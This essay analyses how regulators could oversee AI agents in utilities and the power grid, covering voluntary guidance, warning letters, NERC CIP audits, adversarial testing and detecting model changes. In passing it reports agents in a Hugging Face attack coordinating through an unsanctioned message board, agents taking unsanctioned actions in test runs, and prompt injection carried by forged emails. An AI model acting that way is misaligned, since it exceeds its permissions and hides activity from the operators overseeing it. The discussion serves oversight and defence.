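The bill's introduction, which IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) covered on September 21, is the latest reported step. The bill is not yet law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Its supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, whose businesses depend on the internet's domain name system. An Infoblox executive praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system. Companies have an interest in official standards that call for their own products, so NIST would need to hear from operators as well.

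Earlier American experience suggests that compliance with a contract clause also needs to be checked. From the end of 2017, the Department of Defense required many contractors to meet a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information, and it relied heavily on their own assurances that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. The department later created a certification scheme that uses outside assessors for some contracts.

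Insurers can exert similar pressure. An insurer may ask on its application form whether each AI agent has its own restricted account, then charge more or refuse cover if the answer is no. An operator that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. But insurers often discover such errors only when they investigate a claim, so the form may not improve security beforehand.

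Guidance can also influence a negligence lawsuit, in which a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Official advice helps a claimant show that the danger was foreseeable and that a remedy existed, though it does not settle the question. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not supply radios. A utility might therefore be liable for letting an agent use an engineer's account even if other utilities did the same.

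The prospect of a lawsuit raises L, the operator's own loss from an incident. In the earlier example, the controls would pay for themselves if the utility expected to bear more than about $13.3 million of the loss, instead of the $5 million in that example. But claimants would have to prove that the missing control caused their harm, and many publicly owned utilities have some legal immunity or a cap on damages.

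A government can turn voluntary guidance into a rule. After the blackout of August 2003, Congress passed a law in 2005 that allowed FERC to make the North American power grid's voluntary reliability standards mandatory. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance in 2014, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. New York's utility commission may make guidance binding in practice without a new rule, by judging utilities' AI procedures against accepted frameworks.

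### The case for guidance, and the objection that nobody checks

Governments can issue guidance quickly. The Five Eyes agencies had published theirs before the summer's incidents, and the ten incident practices appeared about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year from passage to write standards. Security agencies also see attacks across many sectors, which few legislators or individual utilities do, and they can revise their guidance without a vote when practice changes.

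Guidance also avoids committing operators to immature technology. In February 2026, NIST was still asking industry which standards existed for identifying agents and how they might need to change. A regulator that required one method then would have been writing a rule before it knew the right standard, which Moore warns against.

The US administration said in a June 2026 executive order that it prefers voluntary frameworks. Sabin reported that its officials urged other G20 members in early September to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.

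The argument that security practices are too immature to mandate is persuasive for agent evaluations and identity protocols, which are still changing. It is much weaker for separate accounts, least privilege and protected logs, which security engineers recommended for decades before AI agents existed. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise operators to manage agents within existing cybersecurity frameworks. A regulator could require the basic controls now and leave the newer methods to guidance.

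The main objection to guidance is that nobody checks whether operators follow it. When CISA (2026) announced the Five Eyes document, it asked readers for their views through an anonymous survey, so it cannot use the responses to check whether a particular utility has restricted its agent. In the earlier formula, guidance increases neither the chance of detection (d) nor the penalty (F).

Better information may be enough to get operators to adopt cheap controls. Suppose $50,000 of the water utility's $400,000 pays for the restricted account, which lowers the yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 3.5%. This saves the utility $75,000 a year in expected losses, so a manager who learns this from the guidance has a financial reason to act. The other $350,000 pays for engineers to approve restarts day and night, which lowers the chance from 3.5% to 2% and saves the utility another $75,000 a year.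 Guidance will not persuade a manager who counts only the utility's own costs to buy this second control, even though it would save society $600,000 a year.

Defenders of guidance are partly right that operators are checked by insurers, large customers, courts and regulators that adopt it as a benchmark. An auditor needs a description of good practice before finding fault with a utility, and guidance can supply one years before a rule does. But an insurer may read only a form, and a court gets involved only after someone has been harmed. The guidance also lists more than 100 practices without ranking them, so a utility could truthfully tell an insurer or a court that it follows much of the guidance while its agent still uses the engineer's account.

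## Whether operators follow guidance and warnings

The longest attempt to find out whether infrastructure operators follow voluntary security advice concerns NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The framework lists 108 desired outcomes, such as analysing suspicious events to understand an attack, and lets each operator decide how to achieve them. People had downloaded it about 1.6 million times by October 2021, but downloads don't show whether anyone changed their security practices.

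In the United States, one or two lead federal agencies support each of 16 infrastructure sectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) that none of these agencies had measured how far operators in their sector used the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had measured adoption in three sectors, taken first steps towards measuring it in four, and taken no steps in the other nine.

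Agencies have since filled some of the gaps, but their figures measure different things.

| Sector | What the agency found | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | About 95% of contracts included a clause requiring NIST security measures | Whether the contractors applied them |
| Water | 146 of 264 utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment had adopted the framework | What the rest of the sector does |
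| Energy | 71% of the experts who answered a poll reported using the framework | Whether the 77 companies polled are typical |
| Information technology | 63 of 100 small and medium-sized businesses used it | Whether the thousands of other firms do |
| Hospitals | Hospitals that answered a survey had adopted 70.7% of the framework | Whether hospitals with weak security answered |
| Food and agriculture | Unknown | Almost everything, because companies would not share the information |

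The water figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The country has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so 264 is about half of one percent of them. GAO also gives 146 as the number of utilities that requested and received an assessment, so "adopted" may mean little more than that the utility accepted an assessment. Those 146 increased their use of the recommended controls by about 32%, but utilities that ask for help probably intend to improve anyway, and each received an assessment of its own security, which is much more help than a copy of the guidance.

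Agencies say they cannot collect better figures because the framework is voluntary. The Treasury told GAO that it has no authority to make financial companies share adoption data, and GAO's recommendation to the Treasury was still open in April 2025. GAO closed its recommendation to the Department of Agriculture after the department consulted the food industry and found that the level of adoption was unknown.

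GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) examined four sectors and found that no lead agency knew how widely operators had adopted NIST's recommended practices against ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. The FBI had counted 870 infrastructure organisations among ransomware's victims in 2022. The Department of Transportation objected that a survey would provide only a snapshot and that it could not verify operators' answers. GAO replied that a snapshot would at least provide a baseline. By July 2026 only the health department had measured adoption to GAO's satisfaction, using answers that hospitals and other health organisations gave about their own security.

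### Measuring from outside

In October 2022 CISA published its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of the practices it considers most urgent for infrastructure operators. It also offers to scan operators' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, which lets it estimate adoption of the goals without relying on operators' answers. CISA (2025) did this using scans of 7,791 organisations between August 2022 and August 2024, and concluded that the goals had made the most difference in health care, water, communications and government.

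A scan is better evidence than a questionnaire because it detects holes that an operator wrongly believes it has closed. However, all 7,791 organisations had volunteered for scanning, and volunteers are likely to be more attentive than other operators. GAO notes that the results cover only six of the goals. The scans also began at about the time CISA published the goals, and operators might have fixed many of the same faults without them, because the scanning service told them what was wrong. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) has since replaced the version that the data describe.

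Scans of this kind miss most of what matters for the security of AI agents. In the earlier water utility example, CISA could detect an unpatched login page, but not that the alarm agent behind it uses an engineer's account.

Few figures directly measure whether operators follow guidance on agents. The Cloud Security Alliance survey of access controls mentioned earlier is not specific to infrastructure. New York's utilities had until mid-November 2026 to file inventories of their AI systems. Those filings should show whether utilities know which agents they run, but a utility can list an agent accurately and still give it far too much access.

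### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

The best test of rules without penalties comes from the chemical industry, because the cybersecurity figures are so poor. American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a series of accidents had badly damaged their reputation. The worst was at Bhopal in India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

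The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme contained more than 100 management practices, about as many as the Five Eyes guidance on agents. Like that guidance, it let each company set its own targets, so a company told to reduce waste could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

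King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data on toxic emissions that factories had to report to the EPA from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

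Comparing raw emissions would have been misleading, since chemicals differ enormously in toxicity and big factories emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by how small a spill triggers emergency rules. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each line of business and each year, they then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit:

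relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive result meant a factory was dirtier than its peers. The study averaged the results across each firm's factories, giving larger factories more weight, and measured how that average changed from year to year.

Firms that were dirty for their line of business were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. Because of this selection effect, a simple comparison of members with non-members would have made the programme look harmful even if it did nothing. King and Lenox therefore studied improvement over time, and in some of their models they also removed every fixed difference between firms. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up members' improvement.

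This is a fairly strong negative result, because dirty firms usually have the cheapest improvements left to make. But toxic emissions are only one part of what the programme covered, and rare events such as accidents are much harder to study. Non-members may also have copied members' methods, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

The programme did benefit its members. According to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, an accident at one chemical company used to pull down the share prices of others, but this effect became much weaker after the programme began. Investors apparently found membership reassuring, although it did not indicate better performance. King and Lenox had warned of such a "smoke screen", in which a common code makes good and bad companies look alike.

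The association later tightened the programme, partly by requiring outside certification of members' management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King described newer research suggesting that the changes had helped and that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

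A voluntary pledge on AI agents would probably do worse than the original version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions in the EPA's database, so journalists and neighbours had some means of exposing a member that did nothing, but no public database lists which AI agents can operate equipment such as valves. The American government relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline cybersecurity until 2021, and its current advice on AI agents is also voluntary.

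### Warnings about a particular fault

A government can also warn an individual operator about a specific fault. These warnings have had much better results than any recorded for general guidance, although the faults they address tend to be simpler.

The best evidence is a randomised experiment on websites. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) scanned 1.3 million sites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics without shortening visitors' IP addresses, which could breach privacy law. For 4,754 of these sites, they randomly varied whether the owner received an email or a letter, who sent it, and whether it described the fault as a privacy problem or a legal one. They also linked to a free tool that owners could use to check their own sites.

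Among owners who were notified of the fault, 56.6% fixed it, compared with 9.2% of a control group that received no notice. The repair rate was 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about a privacy problem and 76.3% for letters from legal researchers about compliance with the law. This difference cannot all be attributed to the legal wording, because the sender and the medium also changed.

Maass and colleagues could cite a binding law. Their result suggests that a warning works better when a penalty might follow, so it is partly evidence for enforced regulation. A water regulator's letter to a utility about an agent's account would be weaker if no rule prohibited the arrangement. The experiment also doesn't compare specific warnings with general guidance, since every owner who received a message learned about a particular fault. Changing one setting on a website is also much easier than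 changing software that runs a treatment plant.

A case from the water sector comes closer to that problem, though it had no control group. In October 2024 the internet-scanning company Censys found nearly 400 web-based control panels, which staff at American water facilities use to monitor and run pumps, valves and tanks, exposed on the open internet. Anyone with a web browser could view many of them, and 40 let anyone operate the equipment without a password. Censys reported the panels to the EPA and their supplier. Within nine days, 24% of the systems were secure. By May 2025 fewer than 6% could still be viewed or controlled without a password.

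Some of those utilities would have secured their panels anyway, and the EPA and CISA published general advice about exposed panels in December 2024. But the first repairs came before that advice, so it is unlikely to explain their speed. The supplier was also important because it already had a relationship with all of the utilities. Federal agencies have difficulty reaching small utilities, which may distrust an unexpected call.

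Britain now sends warnings continuously. Its vulnerability monitoring service scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of weakness. When it finds one, it tells the organisation how to fix it and tracks the problem until it is fixed. On October 12, 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech quoted by Muncaster that the service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses "from 50 days to just eight".

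That figure applies to only some weaknesses. *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, a UK government press release from February, reports that the median fix time fell from 50 days to eight for faults in domain records, the internet's address book. For other faults, the median fell from 53 days to 32, or about 40%. The service also cut the backlog of critical domain faults by 75% and was resolving around 400 confirmed weaknesses a month.

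The press release is not entirely clear about what the 50 days measure. One passage describes faults that nobody noticed for nearly two months, but the notes define the times as running from the alert to the repair. If the first description is right, much of the gain came from spotting faults sooner. There was also no comparison group, and a median can fall simply because a new scanner finds more faults that are easy to fix. Even so, the improvement in domain faults is large enough that the service probably deserves much of the credit.

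The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* states that government organisations "shall" let the service scan them, but only that they "should" act on its findings through a named contact. A regulator could copy this combination of compulsory scanning and a mostly advisory response without writing detailed rules for every kind of fault.

### Why a named fault is easier to fix

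General advice leaves the operator with a lot of work. To apply least privilege to the alarm agent, someone at the water utility must notice the guidance, find the agent's account, work out which permissions it doesn't need and remove them. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, a number invented for illustration, the utility would complete all four only about 24% of the time. A letter stating that a particular account can change chemical dosing would remove the middle two steps and raise the chance to 49%. Whatever the real numbers are, when advice depends on several people doing several things, some operators won't complete it.

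A letter like that also makes it harder for managers to assume that the advice is meant for someone else. Most would agree that agents should have limited access, and many probably believe that theirs already do. In the earlier formula, the warning lowers C, the cost of the control, because the utility doesn't have to search for the fault. It can also correct a manager's low estimate of Δp, because if a stranger could find an open control panel, an attacker could too. If the sender follows up, the manager may expect trouble for doing nothing, even without a formal penalty.

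Part of the difference, however, comes from the kind of fault that outsiders choose to report, since correcting a domain record may take minutes. The British figures fit this explanation, because the same service got much slower repairs for other weaknesses. Warnings are therefore likely to work less well for expensive controls. A letter might well persuade the water utility's managers to restrict the agent's account, but probably not to pay for round-the-clock approval of its pump restarts.

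Warnings also cover only faults that somebody has found. In response to the letter, a utility could remove the agent's control over chemical dosing but still let it open every valve. Utilities still need general guidance to explain why the agent shouldn't control either.

### Warning operators about agents

Regulators could send some warnings about agents today. If a utility leaves an agent's management page on the open internet without a password, a scanner can find it, as Censys found the control panels. But the Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service* only covers internet-facing systems, and most of the faults described earlier lie behind those systems. An external scan would not show that an internal account has excessive permissions or that a vendor has replaced a model.

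The vendor is the obvious source of that information, because it usually knows which customers run which version of its agent and may be able to see what permissions they have granted. A regulator could ask it to warn every customer whose agent controls dosing, much as Censys and the EPA worked through the panels' supplier. This would work less well when the vendor caused the problem, for example by changing its model, because it is likely to describe the change as an improvement.

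An inventory would give the regulator a more independent way to reach affected operators. Suppose 300 utilities had each filed the name and version of every agent they run, and a researcher found a serious flaw in one product. The regulator could write the same day to the 40 utilities that use it. If the inventory listed only "AI for alarm management", the regulator would have to write to all 300, and the warning would be irrelevant to most of them. New York's commission could make its inventory much more useful by asking for product names and requiring utilities to keep them up to date.

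Regulators could also help operators find their own faults by offering a self-checking tool, as Maass and colleagues did. For agents, the equivalent would be a small program that lists every machine account able to change a physical setting. A utility would run it inside its own network and get a list as specific as any warning letter. But unless the utility had to report the result, the regulator would not know whether it had run the program.

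Sending warnings has become riskier because attackers can use AI agents to act on them. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose own agents could find a flaw when he knew only "roughly what it was about". He could have exploited it well before the public fix was available. A notice to hundreds of utilities about a flaw in a popular alarm agent would almost certainly leak, and the leak might tell an attacker enough to exploit the flaw. Even eight days is a long time to fix a flaw when, according to the FBI, some intruders using ARTEX gain privileged access in under three hours.

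The danger is greatest for flaws in software that many operators share, so the vendor should have a fix ready before the regulator writes to anyone. It is smaller for an excessive permission at one utility, because an attacker who learned that some utilities give agents too much access would still have to find out which ones and break into them.

Criminals can also forge warnings. An email urging a utility to change an agent's settings immediately looks a lot like phishing, and Maass and colleagues treated winning the owner's trust as a central part of their problem. The alarm agent itself may also read the mailbox, in which case a forged notice could carry a prompt injection attack. It would be safer for operators to log in to an official site for their warnings and have a person make the changes. British public bodies have been able to view their results by logging in to a portal run by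 the National Cyber Security Centre since December 2025.

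## How a mandatory security audit of an AI agent works

An auditor with legal powers can demand a utility's list of accounts, question the engineer who set up its alarm agent and watch the agent run, none of which an outside scan can do. The best-developed procedure for such audits comes from the North American power grid, where companies must follow the NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008, long before anyone sold AI agents to utilities, but FERC's auditors have now begun to apply the standards to AI tools.

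### The grid audit, step by step

Six regional bodies do most of the auditing on NERC's behalf. NERC's rules require them to audit the companies that run the transmission system at least every three years, and they audit others on a schedule based on risk. FERC has also led several audits each year since fiscal year 2016, with NERC and regional staff taking part. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes how FERC conducts them.

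Suppose a power company runs an agent much like the water utility's. It sorts control-room alarms and can reclose certain circuit breakers after a fault. An installer has given it an engineer's account.

The auditors first decide which systems the audit covers. The company must already have rated its control systems as high, medium or low impact, and the rating determines which requirements apply. The standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A computer that lets an agent operate breakers probably meets that test. An agent that only ranks alarms is harder to classify, although a badly ranked alarm could easily leave a fault unattended for 15 minutes.

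The auditors next request documents and hold calls to discuss them before they visit. For the agent, they would want the account list, the records of who approved each account's access, network diagrams and change records. FERC's auditors check some requirements by sampling, which could easily miss an agent. If a company has 400 accounts and agents use two of them, a random sample of 30 has about a 14% chance of including at least one of the two. Asking for a separate list of machine accounts would help in other cases, but it would miss this agent because its account is listed under an engineer's name. The login records might reveal the agent because they would show activity every night for a month, which is unusual for an engineer.

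During the visit, the auditors interview specialists, managers and the staff who do the daily work. They also inspect equipment and watch employees demonstrate their procedures. These demonstrations are useful because they can contradict the paperwork. For example, if the auditors ask to see how the agent recloses a breaker, they will see whose login it uses.

The auditors then sort their findings into potential noncompliance and voluntary recommendations. If nobody approved the agent's access, that is potential noncompliance. If the company never tested the agent against prompt injection, the auditors could probably only recommend a test, because no CIP standard specifically requires one.

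If auditors find a violation, the company prepares a mitigation plan that states the cause, the remedy and a timetable, and the regional body checks that the company has done the work. A good plan for this company would give the agent its own account and stop installers from reusing staff accounts, so that the next agent does not have the same fault. The company may also face a penalty that depends on how serious the risk was, as Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits* explains.

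### What federal auditors found in 2026

On October 13, 2026, FERC staff published three lessons from their audits in the year ending September 30. Ampyx Cyber reports that most of what the companies had in place met the mandatory requirements, but that potential noncompliance and security risks remained.

The first concerned new power plants, mainly solar, wind, battery and similar plants. Some were selling power before their owners had assessed their control systems under the standards, and some owners had not registered with NERC. Several companies building in phases had planned to wait until the last phase was complete. One ran above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered.

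The second concerned several companies' generators, which a parent company or contractor was running from one control point. Together the generators qualified as medium impact, but each company had rated its own systems as low.

The third lesson was about AI tools, which the staff found increasingly embedded in networks that fall under the CIP standards. FERC calls them "super intelligence" tools. Its examples, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The staff considered the tools generally controlled, but companies handled the tools' access differently. The relevant parts of the personnel standard, CIP-004-7, require companies to approve access to control systems and to sensitive information about those systems according to need, review it periodically and remove it promptly when someone no longer needs it.

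The finding of "generally controlled" is thin evidence because the audits are non-public and covered only "several" companies. Outsiders cannot tell how many used AI tools or how badly the worst one managed them. FERC's examples are also general-purpose office products that people mostly use as assistants, and good control of Copilot would not show that a company could safely let an agent operate breakers. The clearest lesson for operators is that federal auditors already examine what AI tools can access under the existing rules, without waiting for an AI standard.

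The second lesson may matter as much for agents, although FERC did not connect it with AI. Suppose a vendor runs one agent service for ten generating companies with 200 megawatts each. Each customer considers itself small, but the service could control 2,000 megawatts, which is above the 1,500 megawatts at which a control centre for generation becomes medium impact. However, NERC defines a control centre as a facility that hosts operating personnel, so a vendor's service with no human operators might not count as one.

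Auditors would also have to look beyond the company's premises. In 2025, FERC staff advised companies to check the work of third parties that perform compliance duties for them and to consider the compliance risks of cloud services. Both points apply to an agent whose model runs in its vendor's cloud.

### New York's inquiry

The New York Public Service Commission's September order on AI covers many more kinds of utility than FERC does, but in less depth. It is closer to compulsory self-reporting than to an audit, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. Besides filing their AI inventory and procedures, utilities must state whether each tool uses conventional machine learning or generative AI, and report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).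 Neither account mentions interviews, site visits or tests of the tools.

There are no known findings yet. The commission's order lists its concerns, including hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and what it calls "functional brittleness". National Grid, one of the state's largest utilities, said it would provide the inventory and cited its existing policies. Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI to spot equipment problems and improve inspections.

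The type of model is a poor guide to the danger, since a generative tool may only draft letters to customers while a conventional one may shut down a pump automatically. If utilities also reported which tools can act without a person's approval, the commission could use the inventory as the first step of an audit and send inspectors to the few utilities whose answers look worrying.

### What an audit of an agent should test

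No regulator has published a standard audit for agents in infrastructure. The checklist below combines the grid procedure with the records that Ampyx Cyber recommends utilities keep when an AI tool changes.

| What to test | What the auditor needs to know | Evidence that should satisfy the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Whether the operator knows every agent it runs | A register of each agent's owner, vendor, model and purpose that matches purchase records and network traffic |
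| Identity | Whether logs distinguish the agent from a person | A separate account with a named owner, an approval record and an expiry date for its credentials |
| Permissions | Whether the agent can do more than its tasks require | An export of its actual permissions, and a test in which forbidden commands failed |
| Connected systems | What the agent can read or change, including through other software | A connection diagram and a list of permitted destinations that match recorded traffic |
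| Logs | Whether investigators could reconstruct an action | One past action that the auditor can trace from the text the agent read to the command it sent, in logs the agent cannot edit |
| Human approval points | Whether a person really decides | Workflow settings, approvers' names, and the time each approval or refusal took |
| Behaviour under adversarial testing | What the agent does when someone tries to mislead it | The attacks tried, the number of attempts, every failure, the model version and the results after repairs |

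The first four are ordinary security work, and a competent grid auditor could check them today. The other three need more care.

A required approval step can fail to provide any real oversight. If the auditor finds in the records that an engineer approved 300 actions in a night, spending four seconds on each and refusing none, the engineer is not really deciding. The auditor could test the approval step by having the operator include an obviously wrong request in a drill.

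Logs need to cover what the agent read as well as what it did. ReliabilityFirst's *Artificial Intelligence and CIP* (2023), guidance from one of the six regional grid bodies, advised that any AI should be able to show how its output derives from its input. A record of the alarms, emails and documents the agent received, and of every command it issued, is more reliable than asking a language model to explain itself, because the model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer.

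The operator also needs records of events the agent did not flag. Energy Central's *CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, a practitioner's post, asks what a utility would show an auditor if its AI monitoring tool failed to flag something that proved to be a breach. If the tool kept only the alerts it raised, the utility would have nothing to show.

When several agents work together, they can produce more records than an auditor can read. In the Hugging Face attack, the evaluation organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The logs would therefore have to be searchable by agent, time and action.

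Adversarial testing requires many runs, because an agent may resist an attack nine times and fall for it on the tenth. Ampyx Cyber cites a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that found agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber testing runs, or about 8%. An agent with that failure rate would pass ten runs in a row 43% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if an agent has no failures in n independent runs, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such runs is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and at 1% an agent that handles 300 alarms a night could still make three errors. These results apply to real attacks only if the test attacks resemble them, and a real attacker will keep trying new ones.

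A post on Energy Central in February 2026 went further, arguing that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or definitively fix its faults. It concluded that agents should never control or monitor the bulk grid, and that no one should rewrite CIP-004 to give them the access of a trained and vetted employee. The premise is right, as the figures above suggest, but the conclusion is too broad. An auditor can check a gateway that forwards commands for three breakers and rejects everything else, however unpredictable the model behind it is. The agent should have that access only if the company could tolerate it operating those three breakers at the worst possible moment, however much the model has been tested.

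### When the model changes after the audit

Even a thorough audit describes the agent only as it was when tested. If the auditors visit the power company every three years and its vendor replaces the agent's model every two months, they will have tested only one of the about 18 models the agent runs on between visits.

Under the grid standard CIP-010-4, a company's configuration baseline lists each covered system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. None of these changes when a vendor replaces an AI model on the vendor's own computers. For high-impact systems, the company must check for changes to the baseline at least every 35 days, but those checks would not detect the new model. Ampyx Cyber notes that new features and data connections can also bypass a utility's change process, for example when an employee connects an approved tool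 to another source of data.

One remedy is to review the agent whenever something important changes. Ampyx Cyber lists seven kinds of change that should reopen a decision, including new permissions, a new model version and changes to when a person must give approval. For a new model, the operator would record its identifier and date, test it and decide whether to go back to the old one. These reviews are timely only if the operator learns of the change, so they depend on a notice clause that a small operator may struggle to get from its vendor.

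The triggers for a full review also need limits. If every small edit to the agent's instructions required one, staff would soon approve edits without reading them. A full review makes sense when a change lets the agent see or do more, or when the model changes. A quick check is probably enough for other changes.

Continuous monitoring can catch changes that nobody announces. A new grid standard, CIP-015-1, will require companies to monitor traffic inside the networks of their high- and medium-impact systems. FERC approved it in June 2025, with a compliance deadline of October 2028. MRO (2026), the regional body for the Midwest, reports that FERC has also ordered the standard extended to cover some access-control systems outside those networks. This monitoring could reveal that an agent had contacted a breaker controller for the first time, but probably not that the agent was running a new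 model, because the new model would exchange the same kinds of message with the same addresses.

To detect changes in the agent, the company has to monitor its behaviour. Each night it could give the agent 200 old alarms that engineers have already ranked. If the agent usually ranks 190 correctly and one Monday ranks only 150 correctly, something has changed, even if the vendor reports no change. The set must include plenty of rare but dangerous alarms, since a model that had become worse only at those could still score well overall. The test costs little to run once the engineers have built it, and a small operator could share one with others that use the same product.

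A weakness of monitoring as a policy instrument is that the results usually go to the operator and not the regulator. A company could switch off a nightly test after too many false alarms without anyone outside knowing. It is probably best to let monitoring and vendor notices trigger reviews, and to use the periodic audit to check that both are working. Auditors could ask the company to list every model change since their last visit, check what it did about each one, and compare the list with the vendor's own.

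### Vetting vendors, and finding enough auditors

Every customer of an agent vendor has to ask the same questions about how the vendor tests models and protects its update system. It would be cheaper for one independent body to answer them once. Senator Mark Warner proposed something like this in the AI AGENT Act, which he introduced on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

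The bill covers consumer agents that shop, post or change account settings on a person's behalf, so it would not apply to the power company's agent. The stated purpose of the discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. Platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let approved agents act for their users (DLA Piper, 2026). The hope behind the bill, as Goodman (2026) describes it in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, is that independent agents could help users find better deals and avoid manipulative website designs.

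Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which would have 180 days to evaluate each agent. The FTC could authorise independent bodies to speed up the evaluations. CyberScoop reports that these bodies would check privacy, data security and whether the agent acts in the user's interest, and that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of the person behind it.

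The consequences for an agent that failed the audit are less clear. A summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) states that only registered agents could access large platforms, but CyberScoop reports that the FTC could remove a provider from its register without being able to stop a platform from using it. A provider that failed would probably lose its guaranteed access but not be banned. The bill is not law. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that an objection had blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills in the Senate, though not necessarily this one.

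Congress could apply the same design to agents for infrastructure. A certificate could cover the vendor's testing, update security and promise to announce model changes, which a small utility cannot check itself. It could not show which account the utility gave the agent, so someone would still have to audit the utility. It would also go out of date quickly, because a vendor that releases a new model every two months would release about three during a 180-day evaluation. A certificate would have to name the model it covers, and the certifier would need a much faster test for updates.

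Either kind of audit needs people who understand control equipment, account security and how language models fail. Few people know all three, and there is no reliable count of them. American water systems alone might need about 145 full-time auditors. This rough estimate assumes that a tenth of the country's 50,000 or so community water systems run agents, that each of these systems needs an audit every three years, and that each audit takes two people two weeks.

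The Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors shows how far demand for security assessors can exceed supply. The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment, but fewer than 100 firms were authorised to conduct assessments when it began phasing in the scheme in November 2025. Those assessments cover conventional security, which has far more trained people than agent security does.

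Because specialists are scarce, regulators could divide the work. Ordinary security auditors can check accounts, permissions and connections at each operator, while a small central team of specialists tests each widely used agent once and gives the auditors the results. An operator that has heavily customised its agent would still need a specialist's visit.

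## What audits and inspections change

Specialist auditors are worth training only if their visits change what operators do. The best evidence on this comes from workplace safety and pollution control, where researchers had injury and emissions data that did not come from inspectors' reports.

### Random safety inspections in California

Inspectors often visit workplaces where someone has just been hurt. Injury rates usually fall after a spike even without an inspection, so comparing rates before and after a visit would overstate the effect of inspections. California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, made a better comparison possible by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006.

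*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Each chosen workplace was matched with one in the same industry and region. If several qualified, the researchers used the one closest in number of employees.

The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that employers must keep, because inspectors often order employers to fill gaps in those logs. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after an inspection even if it made the workplace safer. After the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

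The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of comparison firms. However, the sales estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

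The study was less random than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they built the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence "moderate" for this reason.

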